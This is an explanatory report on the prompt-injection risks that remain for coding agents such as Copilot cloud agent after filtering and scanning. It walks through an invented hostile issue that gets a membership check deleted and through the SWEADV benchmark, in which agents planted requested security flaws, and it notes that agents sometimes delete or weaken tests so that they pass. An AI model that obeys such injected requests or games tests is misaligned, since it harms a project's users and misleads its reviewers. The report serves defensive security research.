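# Security risks that remain in coding agents after input filtering and output checks

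## How coding agents work, and how their inputs and outputs are checked

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task. Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent all work this way. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, describes tools that run shell commands, install packages, use the network and push code by themselves, often with the developer's full permissions and with confirmation prompts switched off.

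Much of what a coding agent reads comes from strangers, and what it writes may become software that other people run. Vendors therefore use input filtering (also called input sanitisation), which removes or blocks suspect text before the model reads it, and output checks (also called output sanitisation), which automatically test or scan what the agent produced before it takes effect. Some attacks and some ordinary mistakes get past both, even when every filter and scanner works as designed.

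### The loop and the things around it

A repository is a project's folder of code and the history of its changes. On a hosting site such as GitHub, people post issues, which are bug reports or requests, and a stranger can usually post one on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone with write access has to accept before it merges into the main code.

Repositories also run automatic jobs, which GitHub calls workflows, in response to events such as a new issue or pull request. A typical workflow compiles and tests the code, and others publish releases. These jobs often need credentials, which they hold as access tokens. A token is a string of characters that works like a password with limited permissions. Any program that can read a token can do whatever the token permits.

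When a developer assigns an issue to Copilot cloud agent, the agent starts a new development environment for that task on GitHub Actions, the same system that runs workflows, according to GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). The model receives the text of the issue and outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model processes before it selects the next action. The agent uses these steps to install the packages that the project depends on, compile the code, run the tests, read the errors and edit again. This cycle is called the build and test loop, and when it ends, the agent opens a pull request. A failed workflow can also lead to this loop. GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026) describes a button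 that users can click to have the agent investigate the failure, push a fix and ask for review.

Most projects have conventions that a newcomer could not guess, so owners write them down for agents in instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent loads the file as guidance from the owners. OWASP advises teams to review changes to these files as strictly as changes to their build systems, because anyone who alters one influences every later session.

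### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions in text from someone who has no authority over it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's prompt, as any visitor to a public chatbot can. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text where the agent will come across it while working for someone else.

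Indirect prompt injection is the main worry for coding agents, since strangers can rarely type into a company's agent but can post on its public repository. OWASP lists issue bodies, review comments, README files, dependency changelogs, web pages and error messages as carriers. Error messages are easy to overlook, but an agent debugging a failed test needs to read the error output, which may come from somebody else's package.

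Issues are hard to filter because they are already requests. A maintainer who assigns an issue to a coding agent wants the agent to do roughly what the reporter asks, so a filter that blocked every instruction in the issue would also block the work. This is one reason filters remain incomplete in principle.

### The protections around Copilot cloud agent

GitHub documents this agent's protections one by one. Several of the settings changed during 2026, so the dates matter.

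The first protection limits who can start the agent. As of June 2026, only users with write access can start GitHub's agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. Automations, which run the agent on a schedule or in response to events, also ignore events from users without write access by default. The check covers only an account's permissions, not the text, so an outsider's issue can still reach the agent once a maintainer assigns it. GitHub lists hidden messages in assigned issues as a risk.

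To guard against those messages, GitHub filters hidden characters out of user input before passing it to the agent. Its example is an HTML comment, which is markup that a web page contains but does not display. With the filter, the maintainer who assigns an issue and the model that works on it read more nearly the same text. Any text that a person can see still reaches the agent.

A firewall then limits where the agent can connect, to make it harder to send code or secrets out. It checks the destination of each request against an allowlist. When it blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. As of August 2026, GitHub says the default list covers the hosts that Copilot needs, the package registries of common programming languages, operating system packages, container registries and a few others. The firewall therefore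 doesn't stop the agent from installing a harmful package from a registry on the list. It also covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not the setup steps that owners configure or the servers that connect the agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). GitHub adds that "sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall".

Once the agent has written code, GitHub runs scanners over it, and the agent tries to fix what they find before it completes the pull request:

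- CodeQL is a tool for static analysis, meaning that it scans code for known dangerous patterns without running it.
- Secret scanning looks for API keys, tokens and similar strings that should not be in the code.
- The dependency check compares newly added packages with the GitHub Advisory Database. It looks for malware advisories and for vulnerabilities with a severity rating of High or Critical.

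The dependency check can only match packages against existing advisories, so it misses a newly uploaded malicious package that nobody has reported yet. GitHub turns all these tools on by default, but repository administrators can turn them off, for instance to make the agent faster.

Copilot code review also checks the agent's work, using a language model that reads the proposed changes and comments on them. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended the reviews that repositories request automatically to pull requests by bots, including this agent. The reviewer can judge to some extent what a change means, which the scanners cannot, but it misses a lot. In a post of November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub reported that across the product's three tiers, 69 to 75 percent of findings were real issues (precision) and the reviewer found 57 to 67 percent of real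 issues (recall). Even the most expensive tier therefore missed about a third, and probably more, because GitHub estimated recall against issues that other agents or people had noticed, which leaves out bugs that everybody overlooked. The figures also come from everyday pull requests, so they do not show how well the reviewer handles a change that someone designed to look harmless.

Since June 2026, the reviewer has read the AGENTS.md file at the root of the repository (GitHub, 2026). This improves its comments on a project's conventions, but one bad line in the file could steer both the agent that writes the code and the model that reviews it.

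GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows do not run on its pull request until a user with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run. Workflows may have access to tokens and other secrets, which running the agent's code could expose. GitHub advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. Waiting for approval slows the work, and in March 2026 GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this requirement. Approval is still required by default, and GitHub warns that skipping it may allow unreviewed code to gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

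The last check comes before the agent's work is merged into the main code. The agent can push only to a single branch, a line of changes separate from the main code, and it cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. According to GitHub's documentation of June 2026, a human must review and merge the work, and the person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it. In a repository that requires an approval, someone else therefore has to give it.

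The reviewer who approves a pull request no longer has to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a setting that counts the automated reviewer's approval toward the number a repository requires. The setting is in public preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. The announcement contains no exception for code that the cloud agent wrote. A repository that requires one approval and has the setting on could apparently meet its rule without a second person reading the code, leaving whoever merges it as the only human check.

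### Agentic Workflows

In GitHub's other design, GitHub Agentic Workflows, owners describe a job in a text file, a compiler turns it into a workflow, and an agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex carries it out when, say, a new issue arrives. GitHub is more pessimistic about the agent here. In *Under the hood*, it says it assumes the agent will try to read and write things it should not and will abuse legitimate channels, and the architecture is meant to remain secure even if the agent does so.

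Incoming text first goes through a sanitiser, which GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes. The sanitiser neutralises mentions of other users, so that the agent's text does not notify them, and phrases such as "fixes #123" that would trigger an automatic link. It turns HTML and XML tags into plain parentheses and replaces links to untrusted domains with "(redacted)". It also converts look-alike characters to standard ones, strips control characters and cuts off very long input. Every step works on the form of the text, so a plainly worded English sentence passes through unchanged.

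The agent then runs in a container behind a firewall, with read-only access to the repository. GitHub keeps the model provider's access token in a separate proxy so that the agent never holds it. Read access can still cause harm. Levi reports in *GitLost* that a crafted public issue could lead an Agentic Workflow to expose data from private repositories.

To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent can only record a request, through a mechanism GitHub calls safe outputs. The requests stay in a buffer until the agent has finished, and then a fixed sequence of filters processes them. The filters are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result. They check that the workflow's owner allowed this type of action and that the agent has not exceeded a cap on the number of actions, such as three pull requests in a run. They also remove secrets and unwanted links. Only a separate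 job, which holds the write permission and has no direct contact with the agent, can carry out the remaining requests.

Before that job starts, a second model checks the buffered actions and code changes. It also receives the workflow's original prompt. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it returns separate yes-or-no answers for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches. If any answer is yes, or if the detector crashes, all writes are blocked. The check is on by default wherever a workflow uses safe outputs. Owners can add conventional scanners to it or turn it off.

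By default the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a different prompt that tells it to look for threats. GitHub's work on code review gives some reason to doubt this choice. In the November post GitHub calculates that if one reviewer has a 60 percent chance of catching a bug, two independent reviewers have an 84 percent chance and three have 94 percent, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. But it found diminishing returns after the third run of the same reviewer, because each model tends to miss the same bugs on every run. On GitHub's benchmark, at $3 per pull request, mixing two companies' models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3 to 66.2 percent. Text that misleads the agent may well get past a detector built on the same model, though this is an inference, since the benchmark measured ordinary bugs. Owners can easily choose a different engine for the detector.

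Not every approval step in these products is a security control. In July 2026, GitHub added a feature that holds an agent's less confident changes to issues until someone approves them (GitHub, 2026). GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply the change directly.

### One bug report, from posting to merge

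An invented example illustrates the information available to the gates. A small open-source project makes a booking calendar for sports clubs. Someone with no connection to the project posts an issue saying that members of partner clubs get a "permission denied" error when they export a shared calendar. The report is polite and includes a believable error log. It suggests removing the second membership check in the export code, because the page has already checked membership.

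All of that is true, but the reporter leaves out that the second check also blocks former members who kept an old link. Without that check, anyone with such a link can download the current members' names and phone numbers, which is what the reporter wants.

Posting the issue does not start Copilot cloud agent, because the reporter has no write access. A maintainer reads the issue, finds it sensible and assigns it to the agent. The trigger check passes because the maintainer has write access. The hidden-text filter finds no hidden text. The agent locates the code, writes a test that reproduces the error, deletes the second check and runs all the tests. They pass because none of them covers former members. The only network traffic is a download from a package registry on the allowlist.

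CodeQL searches for dangerous patterns, and a missing call to this project's own membership function is unlikely to match one. The change contains no secret for secret scanning to find and adds no dependency to look up. Copilot code review is the first gate with a realistic chance of catching the missing call. The reviewing model might find the purpose of the second check if it looks for it, or it might accept the explanation in the pull request, which the agent took from the issue.

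The maintainer glances over the changes, sees no workflow file among them and lets the tests run. They pass again. This repository requires an approval, and the maintainer who asked for the work cannot give it, so a colleague reviews the pull request. She sees a few deleted lines, a new test, passing checks and a neat explanation for the change. She may or may not remember the old links. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers notice such things.

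Agentic Workflows would give a similar result through different checks. The sanitiser has nothing to disarm. The agent requests one pull request, which is within its limit, and the secret filter finds no secret. The detector has the patch and might flag the deletion of a permission check as suspicious. But it works only from the buffered material, not the live repository, so it cannot look up what else depends on that check.

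A coding agent's residual attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can still cause harm when the filters and checks are working as designed. In the calendar issue, for example, nothing malfunctioned, but the hostile text looked like ordinary work.

Small changes to this example produce three other risks. One is manipulation through trusted people and files. The same suggestion could come from a trusted contributor, meaning a person or account that has write access or whose changes the maintainers accept with little scrutiny. The trigger check would correctly let that contributor's comments through. The suggestion could also appear in AGENTS.md as a project rule about permission checks, which the agent would load as guidance from the owners.

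The project can end up with the same hole without an attacker. Even if the reporter is honest and proposes no fix, the agent can delete the check because that makes the failing test pass. Researchers call a fix that passes the available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. Plausible patches that are wrong or insecure are a separate risk, and an attacker can exploit them later. OWASP warns that agents sometimes delete or weaken tests to get a passing result, and that tests written by the same agent that wrote the code provide no independent assurance.

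Finally, harm can enter while the agent builds and tests the code, even if the issue and the fix are both sound. A package it installs can run code during installation or print a message that the agent mistakes for guidance. OWASP describes attackers who watch for nonexistent package names that models generate, then register malicious packages under those names. The firewall would allow the download, and the dependency check would not flag the package until someone had filed an advisory.

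### Broken filters and working filters

These risks differ from ordinary security bugs in the products. If an HTML comment reached Copilot cloud agent because the filter failed to recognise an unusual way of writing one, that would be a flaw in the filter, and GitHub could patch it. Such bugs turn up regularly. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), a security firm found ways out of the built-in browsers of five coding assistants, and two of the vendors, Cursor and GitHub, have fixed theirs. The calendar issue, by contrast, contained no hidden text, so no patch to the hidden-text filter would have stopped it.

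GitHub makes much the same distinction for Agentic Workflows. Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists five threats and the "residual risk" of each. For prompt injection, the residual risk is that the agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits", which describes the calendar patch well. GitHub proposes monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review to address this, rather than a better text filter. For tampering with a workflow's configuration, GitHub concedes that someone who has compromised the source repository can change the workflow at will, and it relies on code review, commit signing and rules that protect the main branch.

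The line between patchable flaws and the residual attack surface is not entirely sharp. Under leaked credentials, the same document lists secrets in formats that the scanner does not recognise. Adding a format to the scanner closes that gap, as a patch would, but then another service introduces a new format. These gaps belong to the residual attack surface because the scanner is working as designed. Vendors can keep shrinking this part of it by adding formats, but they have no comparable list for reasonable-sounding bug reports.

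How much a successful attack on one of these products proves depends on whether the checks worked as designed. An attack that relied on a malfunctioning check may stop working once the vendor ships a fix. If every check worked as designed, a later version of the same filters will probably let the attack through too, unless the vendor also changes what the agent is allowed to do or who reviews its work.

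## Arguments about what filtering can and cannot do

### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection is a database problem much like prompt injection, and programmers have largely solved it. Suppose a website looks up members by surname and builds each command by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL, the language used for database commands. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database fixes the meaning of the command before it fills in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor types as a surname to search for.

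A language model has no equivalent of a database parameter, which the database cannot run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model predicts the next token in a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The owner's instructions, a stranger's issue and the log of a failed test all end up in the same sequence. Developers can put markers around the untrusted parts, which makes injection harder, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model likely to treat the marked text as data but doesn't guarantee it.

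David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection, and calls models "inherently confusable". The phrase alludes to the "confused deputy", a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its privileges.

Companies that build agents say much the same. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that the problem, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". These companies have little commercial reason to exaggerate the weakness, although calling it unsolvable lowers customers' expectations of them.

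The argument rules out a guarantee, but it does not determine how often attacks succeed. People also receive facts and instructions in one stream when they read a letter, and most do not obey every letter. The argument does undermine filters that work from a list of bad phrases. David C warns against such lists because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is similarly suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he considers 95 percent a failing grade in web security.

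### Harm in the meaning of a request

If language models had an equivalent of parameterised queries, which keep instructions separate from data, it would help an email assistant a great deal, because the assistant should never take instructions from an email it is summarising. It would help a coding agent much less, because an issue is itself a request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the mixing of instructions and data in one context as deliberate. Even perfect separation would not block an issue that asks for a harmful change in the same way that other issues ask for useful ones.

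Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, tested this kind of request. They took real bug reports and added a requirement for a small helper function, named in the style of the project, that would introduce a security flaw. A language model then judged whether the request was hostile. It had the issue, the agent's patch and the findings of conventional scanners in front of it, and it still missed many cases. The researchers sampled 600 of the misses and sorted them by the judge's stated reasons. In 359, the judge had taken the planted code for part of an ordinary fix or feature. In another 161 it had looked for an open statement of bad intent, which a competent attacker would hardly supply. (A model did the sorting, and the researchers confirmed about 95 percent of the labels they checked by hand.)

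Some of those misses look avoidable. In one, a request for an option to skip certain checks came with code that wrote fingerprints of the project's secrets to disk. The option does not need that code, and a more careful judge could have noticed the mismatch. The harmful edit to the booking calendar in the previous section is harder to catch because it is exactly what the issue requests, and the issue does not mention the former members' old links. To learn about those links, even a better judge would have to look in the rest of the code or ask someone who remembers them.

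Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe a related case in which an issue lists steps for reproducing a bug, one of which runs code from the attacker's website. The step is relevant to the task, and human developers follow such instructions too. The researchers argue that even a perfect model could not determine whether the step is acceptable, because that depends on how much risk the owner wants to take. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people.

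### Why no scanner can recognise all malicious code

Computability theory rules out a perfect scanner for output checks, even though the code they examine is more precise than English.

No checker can always finish and correctly answer, for every program, whether running it will delete the user's files. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that contains a copy of it, runs it on the program's own code, and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would delete the files if the answer was "harmless" and stop without touching anything if the answer was "harmful", so the checker would be wrong in both cases. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, generalises this to any question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

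This limit is weaker than it sounds because it concerns a procedure that must handle every possible program, including programs built to contradict their own scanner. A ten-line patch to a booking calendar is not built that way. Scanner designers also avoid the theorem by relaxing one of the scanner's guarantees. A scanner may miss some harmful programs, flag some harmless ones, or leave some undecided. A very cautious project could reject every change that its scanner fails to prove safe, but it would also reject a lot of good work.

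Scanners are useful for finding the known patterns they look for. In the tests by Trad and colleagues, the scanner Semgrep did best on flaws that involve a recognisable call, such as running a system command, and worse on flaws that depend on context, such as code that takes far too long on certain inputs. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (2024) also describes scanners as a practical way to find vulnerabilities during development, but notes that few of them detect the more specific and difficult classes. Scanners have some value even if they catch no attackers, because an attacker who expects one has to avoid the easy methods.

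The theorem is probably not the main obstacle for coding agents, because whether code is malicious depends on what its owners want as well as on what it does. A function that erases a folder can be sabotage in one project and the main feature of another. In the calendar, anyone can work out that the patch lets people with a link export the member list. But even a checker that predicted behaviour perfectly would need a rule that former members must not export the list, and filters and scanners cannot supply that rule. If a project has written such a rule as a test, an ordinary test run catches the patch.

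### The case for imperfect layers

The remaining risk may still be acceptable. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, point out that human assistants fall for phishing emails and install malware by mistake, but still avoid clearly absurd actions. They propose a similar standard for agents, under which attacks should require knowledge and money to succeed.

*AgentSys* (2026) describes training a model to follow instructions in the part of its input reserved for the user and ignore those in the part reserved for data, but cautions that models become more susceptible to injected instructions as they get better at following instructions. Limiting an agent's privileges reduces what a successful attack can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so the system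 has to check those separately. Vendors can also find and fix weaknesses quickly. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as optimistic that a rapid response "can continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time".

At least one vendor is acting on such confidence. According to Willison, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its paid plans in 2026. In this mode, Claude Code works without asking the developer to confirm each action. The change is evidence of what Anthropic believes about the risk, but it does not measure the risk itself.

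Several layers of defense give less protection together when they miss the same attacks. In an invented example, a project receives 1,000 hostile issues. Its text filter misses 40 percent of them, its code scanner misses 45 percent and its reviewing model misses 30 percent. If the misses are independent, 400 attacks pass the filter, 180 of those pass the scanner, and 54 of those pass the reviewing model. If the misses overlap as much as possible, every attack that gets past the reviewing model also gets past the other two, and 300 get through, more than five times as many with the same error rates.

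There is some evidence that the same attacks tend to succeed against different models. Trad and colleagues gave 750 hostile issues to agents built on three different models, and 206 of the issues succeeded against all three. If the successes had been independent, the models' individual rates imply that about 103 would have done so. The models were writing patches, not acting as filters. Some of the overlap may also reflect how easy the bugs were to fix, since an attack counted only if the patch passed the tests, and an easy bug is easy for every model. However, GitHub found that repeated runs of one code reviewer tend to miss the same bugs, which also suggests that failures overlap.

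Layers of different kinds should have fewer failures in common than three models do. For example, a lookup of known bad packages and a filter for hidden text fail for unrelated reasons. But attackers choose what to send, and a politely worded issue with no hidden text, new package or dangerous function call gets past every layer that checks form. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the layers fail independently in accidents, but not when an attacker knows what they look for.

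Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 5.4 percent chance of succeeding, as in the independent case above, the chance that at least one of 20 unrelated attempts succeeds is 67 percent. One argument for layers is that attempts made through public issues leave a trail. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and recommends monitoring for the failed ones.

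### False alarms when attacks are rare

Filters also cause problems when nobody attacks, because they flag some ordinary requests by mistake. In a second invented example, a company's agents receive 10,000 requests, 10 of them hostile. The filter catches 60 percent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the ordinary ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 6 | 4 | 10 |
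| Ordinary | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All requests | about 506 | about 9,494 | 10,000 |

Only 6 of the 506 alarms are real. If the filter blocks whatever it flags, the company rejects about 500 legitimate requests to stop 6 attacks, and 4 other attacks still get through. A person who checks each alarm instead will see about 83 harmless requests for every attack and may well start approving requests without checking them carefully. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people can approve unsafe actions.

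The problem comes more from the rarity of attacks than from the quality of the filter. If half the requests in a test set were hostile, 92 percent of the same filter's alarms would be correct. A benchmark with many attacks can therefore make a filter look far more practical than it would be in a company's issue tracker. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.06 percent.

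False alarms complicate the case for adding layers. Suppose the company installs three filters like this one, whose errors are independent, and stops a request if any of them flags it. Fewer attacks get through, but the filters together flag about 14 percent of ordinary requests, or some 1,425. A company can accept that if an alarm only triggers a quick automatic check, but hardly if each alarm interrupts a developer.

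### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Given these limits, some security engineers prefer to assume that hostile text will reach the agent and to restrict what the agent can do next. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, no matter how persuasive the attacker's text is.

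The trifecta is a good test for data theft by the agent, which is the only use Willison proposes for it. The calendar attack does not require it. The agent can work on a public repository, with no secrets and no network connection, and still write the patch that deletes the membership check. The theft happens later, through the calendar program, which has the members' phone numbers and an internet connection. Once the maintainers merge and publish the code, anyone with an old link can get the numbers.

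Meta's Rule of Two is broader. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must not run autonomously and requires supervision, for instance by a person who approves its actions. Because property C includes changing state, the rule covers sabotage as well as theft.

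Whether Meta's rule covers the calendar depends on what counts as a sensitive system (property B). The agent reads a stranger's issue (A) and opens a pull request (C). If the development environment contains nothing sensitive, the agent has only two properties and passes. If the main code counts as sensitive because members' data will depend on it, the agent has all three and a human must approve its work. The second reading seems better, because merged code will run with access to whatever the calendar holds. But it requires the same approval that GitHub already requires by default, so the protection depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the work. Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

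Meta also sketches a coding agent that works quickly on internal systems and so keeps properties B and C. To remove A, the system filters everything the agent reads by author. This would block the stranger's issue but let through the same suggestion from a trusted contributor, or from a maintainer who found the report sensible and retyped it. A strict filter would also withhold much of what a developer needs to fix bugs, such as error messages from outside packages. Meta expressly says the rule does not cover some threats, including agents' own mistakes.

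### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Other designs split the agent into parts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They describe several ways to do this, and three matter most here.

In plan-then-execute, the agent writes a fixed list of steps before it reads anything from outside. Hostile text can then change the content of a step but cannot add a new step. If the plan is to read today's appointments and email them to the boss, an attacker who controls an appointment can alter the email's body but not its recipient.

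The dual LLM design goes further and uses two models. A privileged model makes the plan and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. It stores its answer under a label, which the privileged model can pass around without seeing the answer. Ordinary software replaces the label with the answer when a tool runs. In the code-then-execute design, the agent replaces the plan with a complete program, written in advance, that can call tools and quarantined models.

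All of these stop an issue from making the agent send secrets to a stranger if that was never part of the plan. They offer less protection against malicious code. Any legitimate plan for the calendar issue would include the step "Edit the export function", but the code written in that step could still be harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked coding agent need not make a dangerous web request itself, because it can write the request into the code for someone else to run.

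The safest design considered for coding agents lets a quarantined model pass on only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with limits as tight as 30 characters for a function's name. An attack would have trouble getting through, but the agent also loses every explanation and example in the documentation. If a bug report suggested deleting the check that raises an error, a format this strict would remove that suggestion, along with most of what makes the report useful. The agent might delete the check anyway, since that is the shortest way to make the error go away.

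Debugging is hard to do with a fixed plan, even without an attacker. Xiang and colleagues explain that an agent repairing failing tests cannot choose its next step until it has read the error, and each repair may produce a different error. The agent has to change its plan as it works, so outside text can influence the plan. They suggest having a second model approve these changes. It should see only a structured summary of the proposed change, never the raw text, because an attacker can inject instructions into a judge too. Where the request itself is ambiguous, they would ask a person.

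*PlanGuard* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded on the InjecAgent benchmark when an isolated planner drew up a reference set of actions and the system checked the agent's behaviour against it. Xiang and colleagues name InjecAgent among the benchmarks whose limits can create a false sense of security. Nearly all such benchmarks use fixed attack texts that do not adapt to the defence, and the attacker's goal is usually an action very different from the one the user wanted. A score of zero on InjecAgent does not show whether the system would stop a harmful edit to a file that the agent was supposed to edit.

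David C repeats a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger on GitHub can propose a change but cannot merge it, so an agent working from a stranger's issue should be able to do the same and no more. Copilot cloud agent comes close to this, since it cannot approve or merge its own work. Under this rule, reviewers should also treat the resulting pull request as a stranger's code, which they may find hard to remember when a colleague asked for the work and the tests pass.

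## Benchmark experiments with malicious requests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. It lets researchers send hundreds of hostile issues to a coding agent, count how many lead to a flawed patch, and test how many of those patches a filter or scanner would have stopped. Doing the same on a live project would endanger its users. Benchmarks are somewhat less realistic, however, because most leave out the maintainers, permissions and approval steps that surround an agent in everyday use.

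### SWEADV: 750 hostile bug reports

SWEADV, a benchmark by Trad and colleagues, covers three stages of the same attack: whether a screen catches a hostile issue before the agent acts on it, whether the agent complies, and whether a check catches the resulting patch.

The researchers started with 150 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs in open-source Python projects with tests that show whether a fix works. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote five hostile versions of each bug report, 750 in all. Each version still asks for the original fix, but it also asks for a small helper function that contains one of five security flaws:

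- Command execution: the program runs an operating system command that an attacker supplies.
- Unsafe deserialisation: the program loads stored data in a way that lets the data run code.
- Path traversal: an attacker chooses where the program writes a file.
- Denial of service: certain inputs make the program extremely slow.
- Weak hashing: the program computes fingerprints of sensitive values with an outdated method.

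The researchers gave these issues to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source coding agent, running on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 or DeepSeek-R. An attack counted as a success only if the patch passed the project's tests and the planted flaw was active, so a flawed helper that no other code called did not count. An automatic checker looked for the flaw and its connection to the rest of the program. The researchers also ran patched programs in containers with harmless inputs to confirm that the flaws could be triggered.

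On average, 51.7 percent of the attacks succeeded, with similar rates for MiniMax-M2.5 (54.0 percent), GPT-5-Mini (52.5 percent) and DeepSeek-R (48.5 percent). The rates varied more by type of flaw, from 40.0 percent for path traversal with DeepSeek-R to 64.0 percent for weak hashing with MiniMax-M2.5. Trad and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed more often when the flaw fits naturally into a repair, as a few lines of hashing almost always do.

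The agents wrote the flaw into their patches even more often than this, in 75 to 82 percent of cases, but many of those patches failed the tests because the agent had not fixed the original bug. This works out to slightly more than half of the failed attacks. Only the agent's failure to fix the bug protected the project in those cases, so an agent that fixes more bugs would turn some of them into successful attacks.

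The test results did not reveal the attacks. With the hostile reports in place of the originals, the share of bugs fixed fell by about 3 percentage points for MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R and rose by 8 points for GPT-5-Mini. The researchers suspect the hostile reports helped GPT-5-Mini because they contained more detail about how to write the fix.

### How the design affects the success rate

The 51.7 percent figure covers only attacks that had already worked once. The researchers kept an issue only after a trial agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the flaw into a patch and connected it to the program. If the trial failed, the attacking model received feedback and tried again. The trial used the same agent software as the main experiment but a different model, and it did not require the patch to pass the tests. A random hostile issue would presumably succeed less often. But real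 attackers can also test their attacks beforehand by running a coding agent on a copy of a public repository, so the figure is a fair guide to what a well-prepared attacker might achieve.

The researchers had another advantage that would be harder for an attacker to get, because they used each project's actual fix for the bug to decide where the flawed helper should go and what to call it. The attacking model never saw the fix, but its instructions were based on it. An attacker who reports an unfixed bug has no fix to consult. They can often guess where it will go by reading the code carefully, but will sometimes guess wrong.

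The planted flaws also vary in how much harm they could do. All of them take the attacker's input from environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program. Someone who can change those settings on a victim's machine often already has considerable control over it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents write insecure code on request than that an outsider could exploit every patch.

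No human reviewed the patches in SWEADV. This setup matches a project that merges automatically when the tests pass, but most repositories with the protections described earlier would still require an approval. For those repositories, SWEADV measures what reaches the reviewer. It also leaves out the trigger checks and firewalls around commercial products, which live tests such as GitInject are better suited to examine.

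The three models in the main experiment were relatively cheap to run, so the researchers tested whether a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, would refuse the 206 issues that had succeeded against all three. It fixed 98.1 percent of the bugs, and 85.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The comparison does not support Trad and colleagues' suggestion that better coding models may be easier to fool, because the issues were selected for a 100 percent attack success rate against the other three models, and Opus 4.5 resisted slightly more than they did. Still, a model far better at recognising such requests would have rejected many more.

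### What the screens and checks caught

Trad and colleagues tested four models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families as judges. The judges screened issues before the repair, using either a basic prompt or a guided one that listed warning signs, such as hidden behaviour behind a configuration option. After the repair, the researchers ran two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, on the patches, then gave the judges each patch and the scanners' findings. In the combined check, the judges also saw the issue.

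The paper summarises each check by its accuracy, the share of all items that it labelled correctly. These figures are hard to interpret because about 80 percent of the items were hostile. A rule that flagged everything would have scored about 80 percent, more than any check in the study, and would have been useless. Misses and false alarms are more informative:

| Check | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless items flagged |
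|---|---|---|---|
| Judges screening issues, basic prompt | 44.5% | about 66% | about 3% |
| Judges screening issues, guided prompt | 62.3% | about 45% | about 2% |
| Static analysis, average of two scanners | 39.4% | about 76% | almost none |
| Judges checking patches | 55.4% | about 55% | about 5% |
| Combined check, average judge | 65.9% | about 42% | about 2% |
| Combined check, best judge | 75.8% | about 30% | about 4% |

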